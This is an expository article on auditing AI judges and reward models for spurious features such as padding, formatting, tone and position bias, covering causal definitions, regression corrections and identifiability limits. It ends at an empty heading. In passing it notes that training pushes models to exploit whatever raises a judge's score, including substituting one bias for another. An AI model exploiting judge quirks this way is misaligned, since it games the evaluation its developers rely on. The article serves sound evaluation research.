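# Detecting spurious features that influence AI judge scores without affecting true quality

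## What an AI judge measures and when a feature is spurious

An AI judge is a model that scores or compares written answers in place of a human grader. Judges cost far less than human annotators, so developers use them to rank chatbots, pick the best of several drafts and supply the training signal for new models. However, their scores can change with properties that have no bearing on an answer's quality, such as a paragraph of padding, a bold heading or a claim that an expert wrote the text. Researchers call such a property a spurious feature. To show that a feature is spurious, one must show that it changes the score and that it does not change the quality. Most of the difficulty lies in the second step, because quality, unlike the score, is usually not recorded.

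### From an answer to a score

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, write a judge as a function, J(x, c) = y. An item x and a criterion c go in, and a verdict y comes out. The criterion is the quality the judge has to measure: correctness, helpfulness, fluency or something narrower. The item may be one answer, a pair or a longer list. Some judges also receive a reference answer, and some return an explanation or suggestions along with the verdict, as Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) note in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*

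Most AI judges are one of two kinds of model. The first is an ordinary language model prompted with the criterion, the question and the answers. It usually writes out some reasoning and then a verdict. The second is a reward model, a language model modified to output a single number instead of text and trained on examples of preferred and rejected answers. *Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) calls these generative and discriminative judges. A newer kind, the typed decision model, returns a probability for each allowed verdict and writes no text. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) compares eight typed decision models with seven prompted judges and finds that a 2026 language model typically costs 37 times as much per judgment as a typed decision model.

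Whether a judge scores answers one at a time or side by side affects its results. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, asked GPT-5 for scores from 0 to 100 and got only about 20 distinct values. On 7,000 matched pairs, separate scores tied 59.8% of the time, while asking directly which answer was better produced a tie 3.9% of the time. Direct comparison recovers distinctions that coarse scores hide, but the order of the answers can then bias the judge, which can't happen with a reward model that scores each answer alone.

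The damage a distortion does depends on how the score is used. In a ranking of whole systems, a bonus for padding cancels out if every system pads equally. In best-of-n selection, where a program generates n answers to one prompt and keeps the top-scoring one, only differences among those answers matter. Training is the most exposed because it pushes a model toward whatever raises its score, including shifts too small to change a verdict. Lukassen and colleagues found that such shifts are common. Given an irrelevant cue, such as a claimed majority opinion or a fake citation, the median typed decision model kept its verdict but moved its probability by more than 0.10 on roughly a fifth of prompts. Correcting for one spurious feature can also push the trained model to exploit another. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) call this effect bias substitution in *Reward Bias Substitution*.

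### Through quality or around it

A feature of an answer can affect a judge's score by changing the answer's quality or through a side channel that leaves quality unchanged. Adding a missing step to a proof makes the proof better, so a good judge scores it higher. Adding a bold heading may raise the score without changing the proof's quality. In Zhou and colleagues' notation, an ideal judge's output depends only on the task-related quality Q of the answers, while a real judge's output also depends on irrelevant attributes Z of the answers and on the surrounding context C. They define bias as a systematic change in the output when Z or C varies and Q stays fixed. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) describes reward models in the same way, with the learned reward influenced both by factors that matter and by others such as length and style.

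For pairwise judges, Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, give the picture a simple arithmetic form. The log-odds that the judge picks answer a, shown first, over answer b are

θ_a − θ_b + c(x_a − x_b) + κ

where θ is an answer's quality, x records whether it has the feature, c is the strength of the side channel and κ is a constant advantage for whichever answer comes first. With c and κ at zero, only quality decides.

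Bias differs from both plain mistakes and noise. If a judge accepts 7 as the square root of 36, Zhou and colleagues count this as a judgment error rather than a bias, since no irrelevant attribute influenced the verdict. Chehbouni and colleagues borrow the distinction between bias and noise from measurement theory, where random error makes an instrument unreliable and systematic error makes it invalid. Running the judge ten times on the same answer exposes random error, but it doesn't expose a bias such as an extra point for padding, because the judge adds that point every time.

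A third factor may also link the feature to quality in the collected answers, regardless of how the judge behaves. For example, a stronger model may write answers that are both longer and more correct. The prompt can also be such a factor. In Landesberg's data from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots, 81% of the variation in the reference quality labels and 74% of the variation in judge scores lay between prompts rather than between answers to the same prompt. The judge's correlation with the labels was 0.47 overall and only 0.27 within prompts. Anything that varies from prompt to prompt can therefore correlate with both score and quality. Statisticians call it confounding when a feature and a score move together because each is linked to something else.

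### An answer with and without padding

Suppose an AI judge scores answers to the question "At what temperature does water boil at sea level?" for correctness. It gives "At 100 °C." 8 points out of 10, and it gives "Temperature is a subject that many people find interesting. At 100 °C." 9 points. These answers form a counterfactual pair, meaning two versions of one answer that differ, ideally, in a single feature. Both make the same claim about water, so the added sentence raised the score without making the answer more correct.

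One pair is an anecdote. The quantity of interest is the average over many prompts and answers, which Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, define as the average treatment effect:

ATE = E[S(X, Y(1)) − S(X, Y(0))]

Here X is a prompt, Y(1) is an answer with the feature, Y(0) is the same answer without it, S is the judge's score and E is the average. The formula measures how much the score changes on average when someone adds the feature and changes nothing else. An ordinary dataset never shows this change directly, because it contains only one version of each answer, either padded or not.

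Comparing the average scores of padded and plain answers can misstate the effect of padding when one group is correct more often. If 80 of 100 padded answers and 40 of 100 plain ones are correct, and the judge gives 8 points for a correct answer, 4 for a wrong one, and 1 extra for padding, the padded answers average 8.2 and the plain ones 5.6. Padding accounts for only 1 point of that 2.6-point gap. The other 1.6 points come from the difference in correctness and would remain even if the judge ignored padding. If the judge instead deducted a point for padding, the padded answers would still average 0.6 points higher, so the comparison would get the direction of the effect wrong.

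Reber and colleagues describe the same problem with sentiment. If the negative texts in a collection also have more typos, comparing them with positive texts measures the effect of typos as well, and can show a large apparent effect of sentiment on a reward model that does not respond to sentiment. They instead have a language model rewrite answers to change one attribute. Because rewriting also tends to change other attributes, their method rewrites each answer twice so that the unintended changes roughly cancel.

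The average effect can also hide differences between groups of answers. Researchers can estimate the effect of padding by adding it to plain answers or by removing it from padded ones. These estimates cover different sets of answers, and Reber and colleagues warn that the two may differ.

### Spurious relative to a criterion

The extra sentence in the padded answer is irrelevant only because the criterion was correctness. If the criterion had been concision, that sentence would have made the answer worse, and the judge should have given the answer a lower score.

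Chen and colleagues build this into their definitions. An edit preserves the construct (their word for the quality being measured) if the correct verdict stays the same, and changes the construct otherwise. Their example is register, the level of formality of a text. Rewriting a scientific claim in a more formal register should not change the verdict if the criterion is whether the claim is well calibrated, meaning no stronger than its evidence, but it should change the verdict if the criterion is tone.

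The size of an edit doesn't show whether it changes the construct. A rewritten paragraph may preserve the construct, while changing two words, from a method that works "in this basin" to one that works "in all basins", turns a modest claim into an overreaching one. Hedges look like style, but deleting "may" from a claim about evidence makes the claim stronger. Chen and colleagues therefore leave hedging out of their list of harmless edits. They test judges on both harmless edits and edits that change the construct, with one score for invariance to the first kind and another for sensitivity to the second.

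Deciding whether a feature is spurious requires a well-defined criterion, which is often missing in practice. Chehbouni and colleagues looked at how different studies had used SummEval, a standard benchmark for summaries, to test judges on "fluency". The benchmark's instructions define fluency by whether individual sentences are well written and grammatical. One study gave its judge a broader definition that included spelling, punctuation and word choice, while another had its judge pick the more fluent summary without defining the term. Under the second study's wording, there is no reasonably clear answer to whether unusual word choice is a spurious feature until one decides what "fluent" meant. Calling a judge biased before settling the criterion amounts to disagreeing about what it was supposed to measure.

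### Two definitions

Once the criterion is fixed, a feature is spurious if the two answers in a counterfactual pair, which differ only in that feature, have the same quality but different scores. Lamparth and colleagues express the quality condition with a causal graph, in which a causally spurious feature has no direct arrow into the true reward, their term for the quality the judge is supposed to track. Such a feature may still affect quality through other features, as when a longer answer leaves room for a worked example that directly improves quality.

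Their main definition is associational. It refers only to how things vary together in an audit distribution, the collection of answers on which someone tests the judge. Feature φ_i is spurious if

E[R | x, all the other features] does not depend on φ_i

where R is the true reward and x the prompt. In words, once one knows the prompt and the answer's other features, learning whether it has this one does not change the quality one should expect.

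In the boiling-water data, the associational and causal definitions disagree when padding is the only feature on the list. Padded answers are correct 80% of the time and plain ones 40%, so padding changes the quality one should expect and is relevant under the associational definition. It is spurious under the causal definition because adding a sentence about temperature doesn't correct a wrong figure. The definitions agree if the list also includes whether the stated figure is correct, since padding then predicts nothing more about quality, but an auditor usually doesn't have that information.

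Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge that the two definitions differ, and treat the causal one as basic and the associational one as its cautious, observable counterpart. The two coincide only under strong conditions, including that no unobserved cause affects both the features and the reward, and that the answers vary enough. The second condition can easily fail. For example, the number of exclamation marks in an answer cannot exceed its length, so the two features hardly vary independently in very short answers. If the prompt and the other features completely determine a feature, the associational definition counts it as spurious regardless of its effect on quality.

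The causal definition fits the task of detecting bias in a judge. The associational definition is useful for describing the most that observational data (answers and scores as someone happened to collect them) could show, even if true quality were also measured. Under the associational definition, a feature may be spurious in one set of answers and informative in another, even when the judge is the same.

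### Why length resists classification

Length is the most studied possible spurious feature, and neither definition handles it well. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested five judges on two kinds of answer pairs. When the longer answer was merely an expanded version of the shorter one, three judges leaned toward the longer answer, Claude leaned toward the shorter one, and GPT-4o was close to neutral. When the shorter answer had been cut off, all five correctly chose the longer one, with accuracies from 0.88 to 1.00. A judge that ignored length and everything that comes with it would have failed on the pairs with cut-off answers.

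The causal definition is ambiguous for length because there are different ways to lengthen an answer. Adding a missing step improves it, while adding filler or a restatement does not. Xu and colleagues found that the kind of lengthening also affects AI judges' evaluations. GPT-4o-mini chose the more elaborate of two answers with equal content in every pair they tried, but it marked down answers with obvious filler. Because it rewarded the appearance of substance, they recorded elaboration rather than word count as the feature in their controlled tests.

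Under the associational definition, length usually counts as relevant because longer answers are sometimes more complete. The label then covers both the useful and useless parts of length. Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge that length contributes directly through comprehensiveness but also correlates with hedging and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). They also acknowledge that relevance is a matter of degree, and that a yes-or-no split is only the best two-way summary of it. One workable solution is to classify edits instead of features, because adding a sentence with no content can be spurious for correctness even though length is not.

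### The main suspects

Researchers have tested dozens of features. Seven come up again and again.

- Position is the place of an answer in a comparison, and its pull has nearly vanished from the 2026 language models that Lukassen and colleagues tested: swapping the answers changed at most 6 verdicts in 100 beyond chance, against 37 and 21 for two judges from 2024.
- Length no longer pulls in one direction, since all five of those 2026 models penalized padding on the better answer, while *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found almost no length effect in 21 judges on one benchmark and warned against generalizing from it.
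- Formatting covers headings, lists and bold type; in the tests by Xu and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini picked the formatted version of equally good answers every time.
- Tone is the emotional colouring of an answer, and it still moves verdicts in current judges of every type that Lukassen and colleagues tried.
- Cited authority means a book, link or quotation in support of an answer, which earlier judges tended to reward and which the typed decision models of 2026 tend to punish when the citation is fake.
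- A claimed author is a label saying who wrote the text: *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026) found a small preference for human over AI authorship on identical texts, and *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) found an ordering from expert down through human and AI to unknown.
- Model family refers to the actual origin of an answer, and in *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, judges ranked their own family's answers 1.27 places closer to first than judges from other families ranked the same answers.

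The older view that judges favor the first and longest answers is thus out of date for the strongest models, though not for all. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that MiniMax-M2.7, among the more accurate of its eight judges, still changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the answers swapped places.

Several of these features may not be entirely spurious. Tone is the clearest case. Rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone cut the accuracy of a typical typed decision model from 99% to 42%, but both answers in that dataset were correct, and the better one was better because it was clearer and more coherent. An angry or fearful rewrite may have made it less so. Lukassen and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that their citations were invented, so distrusting them may have been reasonable. The evidence for family preference has the same weakness. *Who Judges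 Matters* (2026) points to earlier work in which a simple difference in scores mixed bias with real differences in quality. Models of one family may also share standards for a good answer, some of which could be correct.

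## Finding suspects in scores that already exist

An auditor often starts with scores that a judge has already given. These fit in a table with one row per answer and columns for the prompt, the score and any features computed from the text. In *Who's Your Judge?*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2025) computed such features to tell model judges' scores from human ones. The features include length, the share of distinct words, a readability index, the depth of each sentence's grammatical tree and the frequency of hedges. Adding columns takes little work because nobody has to run the judge again. However, the table usually lacks a column for the quality of each answer, which would matter most.

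### The difference in means

The simplest screen splits the answers by one feature and compares the average scores. If n₁ answers have the feature and n₀ lack it, the difference in means is

D = (1/n₁) Σ S(x, y) [answers with the feature] − (1/n₀) Σ S(x, y) [answers without it]

where S(x, y) is the score of answer y to prompt x. With more and more data, D settles on E[S | W = 1] − E[S | W = 0], where W records whether an answer has the feature. Unlike the average treatment effect, this compares two groups of different answers.

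The sentiment example from Reber and colleagues, with invented numbers, illustrates how much typos can mislead. Suppose a reward model gives a film review 8 points if it has no typos and 6 if it does, regardless of sentiment. Typos are more common in the negative reviews.

| Reviews | Clean (8 points) | With typos (6 points) | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 positive | 80 | 20 | 7.6 |
| 100 negative | 30 | 70 | 6.6 |

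Negative reviews score a full point lower on average, although sentiment has no effect on this model's score. Collecting more reviews of the same kind would make the estimate of sentiment's effect more precise but would not correct the error.

### Adding controls

Comparing like with like removes the error. Positive and negative reviews both average 8 points among the clean ones and 6 among those with typos, so sentiment makes no difference within either group. Statisticians call this stratification. A regression does a similar job for many columns at once by fitting an equation such as

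score = a + b · negative + c · typos

On these reviews, the fit gives a = 8, b = 0 and c = −2. The coefficient b is the score gap between negative and positive reviews that match on typos.

The repair works because the table has a typo column and nothing else separates the two groups. Without that column, b goes back to −1. Stratification also needs a lot of data, because ten yes-or-no features divide the answers into 1,024 groups, many of them empty. Regression gets around empty groups by assuming a shape for the relationship, for instance that typos lower scores equally for negative and positive reviews. If that assumption is wrong, the coefficients can be wrong even when the table has every relevant column.

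### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 instructions, became a test case for this approach in 2024. For each instruction, GPT-4 Turbo gave a probability that a model's answer was better than a baseline model's answer. The average of these probabilities was the model's win rate. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) showed that changing the prompt was enough to shift the win rate. The baseline model's win rate against its own ordinary answers was 22.9% when it was told to be concise and 64.3% when it was told to give as much detail as possible.

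Their correction starts with a logistic regression on the judge's verdicts:

log-odds(m beats b) = (θ_m − θ_b) + φ · tanh(Δ/σ) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) · γ_x

Here θ is the overall strength of the model m or the baseline b, Δ is the difference in length between their answers, and σ is the standard deviation of that difference. The tanh function levels off, so a very large difference has little more effect than a large one. The coefficient φ, fitted separately for each model, measures how strongly length affects the result. The last term accounts for the difficulty γ_x of each instruction. The length-controlled win rate is calculated by removing the length term, converting the remaining log-odds to probabilities and averaging them over the instructions. It estimates what the win rate would be if both answers always had the same length.

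Dubois and colleagues treat length as a mediator: a model affects the verdict directly through the quality of its answers and indirectly through their length, so deleting the length term leaves the direct effect. That holds only if the length coefficient, φ, reflects no differences in quality. But φ is estimated by comparing a model's relatively long answers with its relatively short ones, and the regression doesn't include the quality of individual answers. If a model writes more when it knows more, φ includes the effect of the extra knowledge, and deleting the length term removes that effect along with the effect of padding.

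An attack that Dubois and colleagues tried on their own method shows the problem. They cut GPT-4's answers down to a few characters, except for those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The uncorrected win rate was 3.7%, but the regression predicted 25.9% at equal length because it attributed the losses to shortness, when the cut answers lost because they no longer answered the questions. A penalty on large values of φ reduced the predicted rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the uncorrected rate.

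The correction did better on ordinary answers. The baseline model's range under the different instructions shrank to between 41.9% and 51.6%, and the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, a gain just short of conventional statistical significance. The improvement was uneven. For the June 2023 version of GPT-4, the gap between concise and detailed answers fell only from 13.8 to 12.2 points. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) raised one model's length-controlled win rate from 23% to 29% by changing the requested length. Some of these differences may reflect real quality, since a model told to be brief can leave out something useful. Agreement with Chatbot Arena doesn't show that the scores are free of length bias, because its human voters may also favor long answers.

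Dubois and colleagues also tried stratification. They split the instructions by whether the model's answer was longer or shorter than the baseline's, then averaged the two groups' win rates with equal weight. This measure had a correlation of 0.95 with Chatbot Arena, but the truncation attack raised it by 40.8 points, compared with 8.5 for the regression with its penalty. When one group contains only a few answers, those few can determine half the result.

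### Style control in Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena ranks models by human votes, but its method applies equally well to an AI judge's verdicts. The ranking rests on a Bradley-Terry model, which turns pairwise wins into one strength value β per model. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), from the research group that ran the site, describes how the group added four style terms:

log-odds(a beats b) = β_a − β_b + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄

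The z terms compare the two answers in length, lists, headers and bold type. Each term is the difference between the two answers' counts divided by their sum, then normalized. Dividing by the sum makes a gap of 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) count much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520. Ranking the models by β alone leaves out the style terms. All models share the same γ values, whereas AlpacaEval fitted a separate length coefficient for each model.

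The coefficients changed with the company they kept:

| Terms in the regression | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

Adding length to the regression cut the coefficient for lists by more than two thirds, so most of the apparent preference for lists was associated with length. The length coefficient might shrink in the same way if the regression could include a measure of quality. LMSYS calls its analysis observational for this reason, noting that step-by-step reasoning can make an answer both longer and better. Controlling for style still changed the ranking substantially. Grok-2-mini dropped from 6th place to 18th, and Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

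In 2025 Arena, as the site is now called, added the number of emojis and a tone label from Gemini 2.0 Flash. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, and very negative answers beat negative ones 65% of the time. Arena says the second result is probably because some users ask the chatbot to insult them, and an answer that does this well is a good answer. In these cases the prompt determines both the tone and what counts as quality, which a tone coefficient averaged over all prompts doesn't show.

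Arena still maintains a style-controlled text ranking, and its staff updated the public copy after a user reported a missing model (andreferretti, *Text style control is out of sync*). According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), the site began in May 2026 to count votes from ordinary chats that it had converted into comparisons. These votes favored the answer on the left and models from the same organization as the model used earlier in the conversation, so Arena added a term to control for each bias. In August 2025, it made the plain Bradley-Terry model the default again for its search ranking because style had different effects there, so a coefficient from one kind of task is a poor guide to another. Suspects can also lie outside the text. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a ranking that controls for loading time as well as length and formatting.

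Arena now also uses AI judges to rank models as soon as they come out. These judges, called AutoEvals, are reward models trained on users' votes. Arena's *Product Changelog* (2026) dates their launch to July 30, 2026. A reward model can learn voters' taste for length or emojis from those votes, so its scores need the same screening.

### Features without a prior list

AlpacaEval and Arena could control only for features that someone had thought of. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, extract the features from the data instead. They use a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that re-expresses a long list of numbers as a few active features, which people can often name. The method works on pairs of answers with a record of which one won.

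1. An embedding model turns each answer into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning. Subtracting one list from the other represents how the two answers differ.
2. The sparse autoencoder learns 32 features from these differences, with about four of them active for any one pair.
3. GPT-5 reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and writes a short description, such as "uses emojis". A smaller model applies the description to 300 other pairs, and the feature survives only if these labels correlate with its actual values.
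4. A logistic regression relates each surviving feature z to the outcome, log-odds(A wins) = α + βz + γℓ, where ℓ is the difference in word count.

Movva and colleagues tested this method on seven preference datasets, most of them human. They used AUC to measure how well preferences were predicted. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, and guessing gives 0.5. The features averaged 0.672 and a reward model 0.766, so a short list of nameable features achieved about two thirds of the reward model's advantage over guessing. There was also some evidence that the features matched people's reasons. In one dataset with written explanations, 60.4% of the explanations matched at least one of the pair's active features, compared with 33.3% for a random set of inactive ones.

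Some of the findings were familiar. In Arena votes, headings, lists and bold type raised the predicted win rate by 19 points with length held constant. Others would have been hard to guess. In Community Alignment, a dataset of conversations about values, answers that emphasized sustainability had a predicted win rate 34 points lower. Movva and colleagues read the pairs and found that sustainability was irrelevant to the prompts, so the annotators were apparently marking down answers for going off topic. Dislike of environmentalism is a less likely explanation, since 75% of the annotators placed themselves in the political center or on the left. Staying on topic is part of quality, so an AI judge that showed the same pattern might be judging correctly.

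The method can find only features that differ between the answers in a pair. PRISM, another dataset about values, used answers from 21 language models, which differed in style, tone and willingness to answer. In Community Alignment, a single model wrote four answers with diverse values, which differed mainly in topic. A judge's preference for a confident tone could go unnoticed in Community Alignment because all the answers sounded alike.

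Correctness is a harder problem. Movva and colleagues removed math, coding and other questions with objective answers, because correctness may dominate the verdicts there and text embeddings are unlikely to capture it. On such questions, any feature that tends to accompany correct answers could look like a preference in its own right. They acknowledge that they cannot be sure their features cause anyone's choice, and add that a model can learn from a correlation whether or not it is causal. That is a good reason to investigate a feature, but not to call it a bias.

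### Channel tests and path tests

A long list of candidate features mixes properties of the work with accidents of data collection. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) describe the most elaborate of these procedures for separating the two. Their dataset holds 2.8 million texts, from jokes to patents, with human verdicts such as upvotes, prizes and acceptances. They train one model on the full texts to predict the verdicts and compare it with models that use only criteria people can state. Spurious features would inflate the full-text model's performance, so they need to find them. They count a feature as spurious if it predicts the verdict without capturing the quality in question.

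Channel tests look for signals that come from outside the text, such as the time of day when someone posted it. In one test, Spangher and colleagues scramble the text and check whether the model can still predict the verdict. Scrambling destroys an argument or a plot, so if the model still succeeds, it must be using something cruder. In another, they inspect the most predictive n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words, for anything plainly irrelevant, such as an automatic notice from a forum's software. Neither test is conclusive for subtler features. For example, a scrambled proof still contains the name of the right theorem, and choosing that theorem is part of what makes the proof good.

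Path tests check whether a feature predicts the verdict only because it accompanies something else. Suppose first-person stories get more upvotes. Horror prompts may attract both more first-person stories and more upvotes, in which case the first-person narration isn't causing the extra upvotes. To check this, one can compare first-person and third-person stories within horror, then within romance, and so on. If the advantage disappears within genres, genre accounted for it. If it remains, genre is not the whole explanation, but the cause might still be something other than narration, such as better writers preferring the first person.

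Finally, a language model labels each feature as spurious or not. The prompt defines a spurious feature as one that reflects how an item got into the dataset, or its context, rather than the quality of the work. This is the weakest step for auditing an AI judge, because the language model is itself acting as a judge and may favor the same surface features as the judge under audit. The definition also fits padding poorly, since padding is part of the text rather than its context.

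Spangher and colleagues checked their procedure by planting artifacts. They added a footnote mark to 55% of the successful jokes and 15% of the unsuccessful ones, and in another test they resampled jokes so that the era predicted success. The procedure caught every planted artifact. However, a footnote mark has no plausible connection with being funny, so catching it is little evidence that the procedure would work on length or tone, which are often connected with quality.

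What happens to a feature after it fails depends on its type. If it occurs in more than 60% of the data, Spangher and colleagues stratify by it. If it is a removable piece of text, such as a signature or web address, they delete it. Otherwise they residualize, which means predicting the model's score from the spurious features alone and subtracting that prediction:

corrected score = actual score − score predicted from the spurious features

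When a full-text model predicted upvotes on a Reddit forum for short fiction, correcting for 70 such features lowered its AUC from 0.79 to about 0.74. So the features carried part of the predictive signal, but we can't tell from the drop how much of that part reflected quality.

Residualizing can overcorrect. In the boiling-water example, a regression on padding alone predicts the two group averages, 8.2 for padded answers and 5.6 for plain ones. Subtracting these leaves a correct padded answer with 9 − 8.2 = 0.8 points and a correct plain one with 8 − 5.6 = 2.4, so a 1-point bias in favor of padding becomes a 1.6-point bias against it. Spangher and colleagues acknowledge a related problem, that controlling for length, topic or genre changes what the model is measuring.

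### Suspects without a verdict

Screening can also miss a bias. For example, the same judge gives 8 points for a correct answer, 4 for a wrong one and 1 extra for padding. If 60% of the plain answers are correct but only 35% of the padded ones are, both groups average 6.4 points. The difference in means is zero, so screening doesn't flag padding, even though padding raises the score of every answer that contains it.

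The screen ranks the features it flags by how strongly each is associated with the score, given the chosen controls. Length may rank first because the judge rewards padding, because better answers tend to be longer, or for both reasons. Adding more controls cannot distinguish between these explanations unless the data include a measure of quality. The ranking still helps an auditor decide which features to investigate by editing answers and collecting expert labels, both of which are expensive.

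## Why recorded scores alone cannot separate bias from quality

Collecting more verdicts or consulting more judges generally does not separate a judge's bias, such as a preference for padding, from the quality of the answers. Xu and colleagues prove this for pairwise verdicts, and Shin and Sala (2026) prove a similar result for panels of judges in *VoirDire*. Statisticians call a quantity identified if unlimited data, together with stated assumptions, would determine its value. Recorded scores usually do not identify the size of a judge's bias, so the missing information has to come from an assumption, trusted labels or an experiment.

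### Several explanations for the same verdicts

The proof by Xu and colleagues uses their model of a pairwise judge, in which the log-odds that answer a, shown first, beats answer b are

θ_a − θ_b + c(x_a − x_b) + κ

As before, c is the bias toward the feature x, and κ is the advantage of being shown first. Each answer has its own quality θ. Now pick any number d. Add d times the feature to the quality of every answer, and subtract d from the bias:

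θ′ = θ + d·x and c′ = c − d

The difference in quality grows by d(x_a − x_b), and the bias term shrinks by the same amount, so the log-odds stay the same for every pair of answers. The comparisons therefore provide no evidence for one value of d over another, however many there are.

Suppose there are three answers, A, B and C, and only B has padding. Each row below gives a possible bias and the qualities that go with it.

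| Bias toward padding | Quality of A, B and C | Place of B |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2, −1, 0 | last |
| 1 | 2, 1, 0 | second |
| 0 | 2, 2, 0 | tied for first |
| −1 | 2, 3, 0 | first |

Leaving position aside, all four rows predict that A beats B half the time and that each beats C 88% of the time. The comparisons determine only the sum θ + cx, which Xu and colleagues call apparent quality and which here is 2 for A, 2 for B and 0 for C. A ranking that ignores bias orders answers by apparent quality, so it puts a worse answer ahead of a better one whenever the bonus for the worse answer's padding is larger than the gap in quality.

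In regression terms, the model has one column for each answer and one for the feature, and the feature's column is the sum of the columns of the answers that have it. With 30 answers there are 32 unknowns, but the data can determine only 30 of them. One of the two missing constraints is harmless, because only differences in quality matter and adding a constant to every θ doesn't change them. Without the other, a change in the bias can be offset by changes in the quality of the answers that have the feature. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the mathematics is old and claim "no theorem that would surprise a psychometrician". They object that people report debiased judge scores as if the data had determined the bias.

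Arena's style control could estimate a coefficient for length only because it gives each model a single strength value instead of giving one to each answer. Reading that coefficient as a bias assumes that a model's long and short answers are equally good. If each answer can have its own quality, the data cannot determine the coefficient.

### Why position bias escapes

Position is different because it belongs to the presentation and not to the answer. An auditor can show the same two answers in both orders. The log-odds that the first answer wins are

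θ_A − θ_B + c(x_A − x_B) + κ when A comes first, and

θ_B − θ_A + c(x_B − x_A) + κ when B comes first.

Adding the two lines cancels everything except 2κ, so we can estimate κ without knowing which answer is better. If A wins 70% of the time when it comes first and B wins 60% when it comes first, the log-odds are 0.85 and 0.41, and κ is half their sum, about 0.63.

Swapping the order of the answers doesn't help with other biases, though. In tests by Xu and colleagues on five judges that favored elaborate answers, accuracy was 0.61 with or without a majority vote over both orders, because changing an answer's position doesn't make it less elaborate.

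### What 26 times more comparisons add

Xu and colleagues checked the result on real verdicts. They wrote answers to a request for an overview of the Moon, drawing six statements for each from a bank of 12 true and 12 false ones. They defined an answer's quality as its number of true statements minus its number of false ones. Each set of statements had a terse version and an elaborate version, which added an authoritative-sounding but empty clause to every statement. There were 48 pools of answers, each containing 8 to 40 sets of statements. Four small open-weight judges compared every pair of answers in each pool, in both orders.

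To measure how much the verdicts constrain c, they fixed c at one value, chose the best-fitting values for everything else, and recorded how well the model fitted. They repeated this for values up to 1 above and below their estimate. This produced a curve called a profile likelihood, whose height is measured in nats. A difference of 1 nat means the verdicts are about 2.7 times as probable under one value of c as under another. When the model included a separate quality for each answer, the highest and lowest points of the curve differed by 0.0000 nats in all 48 pools. The curve was just as flat in the largest pools, which had 6,320 comparisons, 26 times as many as the smallest.

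The algebra guarantees this outcome whatever the judges do, so the experiment is mainly a check on the analysis. It does guard against the easy mistake of changing c without adjusting the qualities. An earlier version of the test did this, and the fit got much worse, which made the verdicts look like evidence for one value of c. The fit worsened only because the qualities were held fixed, and adjusting them would have offset the change.

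### What a debiased score assumes

Software will still return an estimate of c, because a Bayesian model adds a prior, a statement of which values are plausible before anyone sees the data. Xu and colleagues use normal distributions centered on zero for the qualities and the biases. Under this prior, the estimated bias is

ĉ = λN·Cov(φ, x) / (λN·Var(x) + 1/τ²)

where φ is apparent quality, N is the number of answers, and λ and 1/τ² set how strongly the prior pulls the qualities and the bias toward zero. If the pull on the bias is weak, ĉ is close to the slope of a regression of apparent quality on the feature. The formula therefore attributes to bias whatever part of apparent quality goes along with the feature. It assumes that true quality is unrelated to it.

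For the three answers above, with apparent qualities of 2, 2 and 0, the usual settings (λ = 1 and 1/τ² = 0.1) give an estimated bias of 0.87. This is nearly right if the true bias is 1 and the true qualities are 2, 1 and 0, because those qualities happen to be uncorrelated with the padding. If the judge has no bias and the true qualities are 2, 2 and 0, the verdicts and the estimate are the same, so the correction wrongly lowers B's score by 0.87 points. Using the data to tune the strength of the prior doesn't solve the problem, since each setting is another assumption about how quality relates to the feature.

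In simulations, where true quality is known, Xu and colleagues varied the correlation between quality and the feature. The correction helped most when there was no correlation and helped less as the correlation grew. In their baseline configuration, it began to do harm at a correlation of 0.50. That point fell to 0.22 when the true bias was small or when pools had 15 answers. It rose to 0.60 when the true bias was large, because removing a large bias is worth losing some real quality. They warn against using any of these numbers as a threshold, and an auditor could hardly do so, because computing the correlation requires the true qualities.

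Correcting for features such as length hurts on some datasets and helps on others. On SummEval, where human raters tended to give longer summaries higher scores, correcting for length reduced the share of the best summaries that the method found from 0.52 to 0.43. On Nectar, a set of chatbot answers ranked by GPT-4, it reduced the share of the best answers found from 0.58 to 0.52. LLMBar contains pairs in which the worse answer was built to look attractive. On one such subset, GPT-4o-mini picked the longer answer in 40% of pairs, although it was better in only 13%, and a correction for length and formatting raised the judge's accuracy from 0.58 to 0.86. But Xu and colleagues fitted that correction to the correct verdicts, so the gain shows that labels can help correct a judge, and is not evidence that the prior's assumption was right.

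Correcting an unbiased judge also makes it worse at finding the best answers. In a simulation, the share it found dropped from 0.86 to 0.79. Xu and colleagues therefore recommend applying a correction only if the corrected scores agree with a few trusted labels at least as well as the uncorrected scores do.

### Cheap judges and frontier judges

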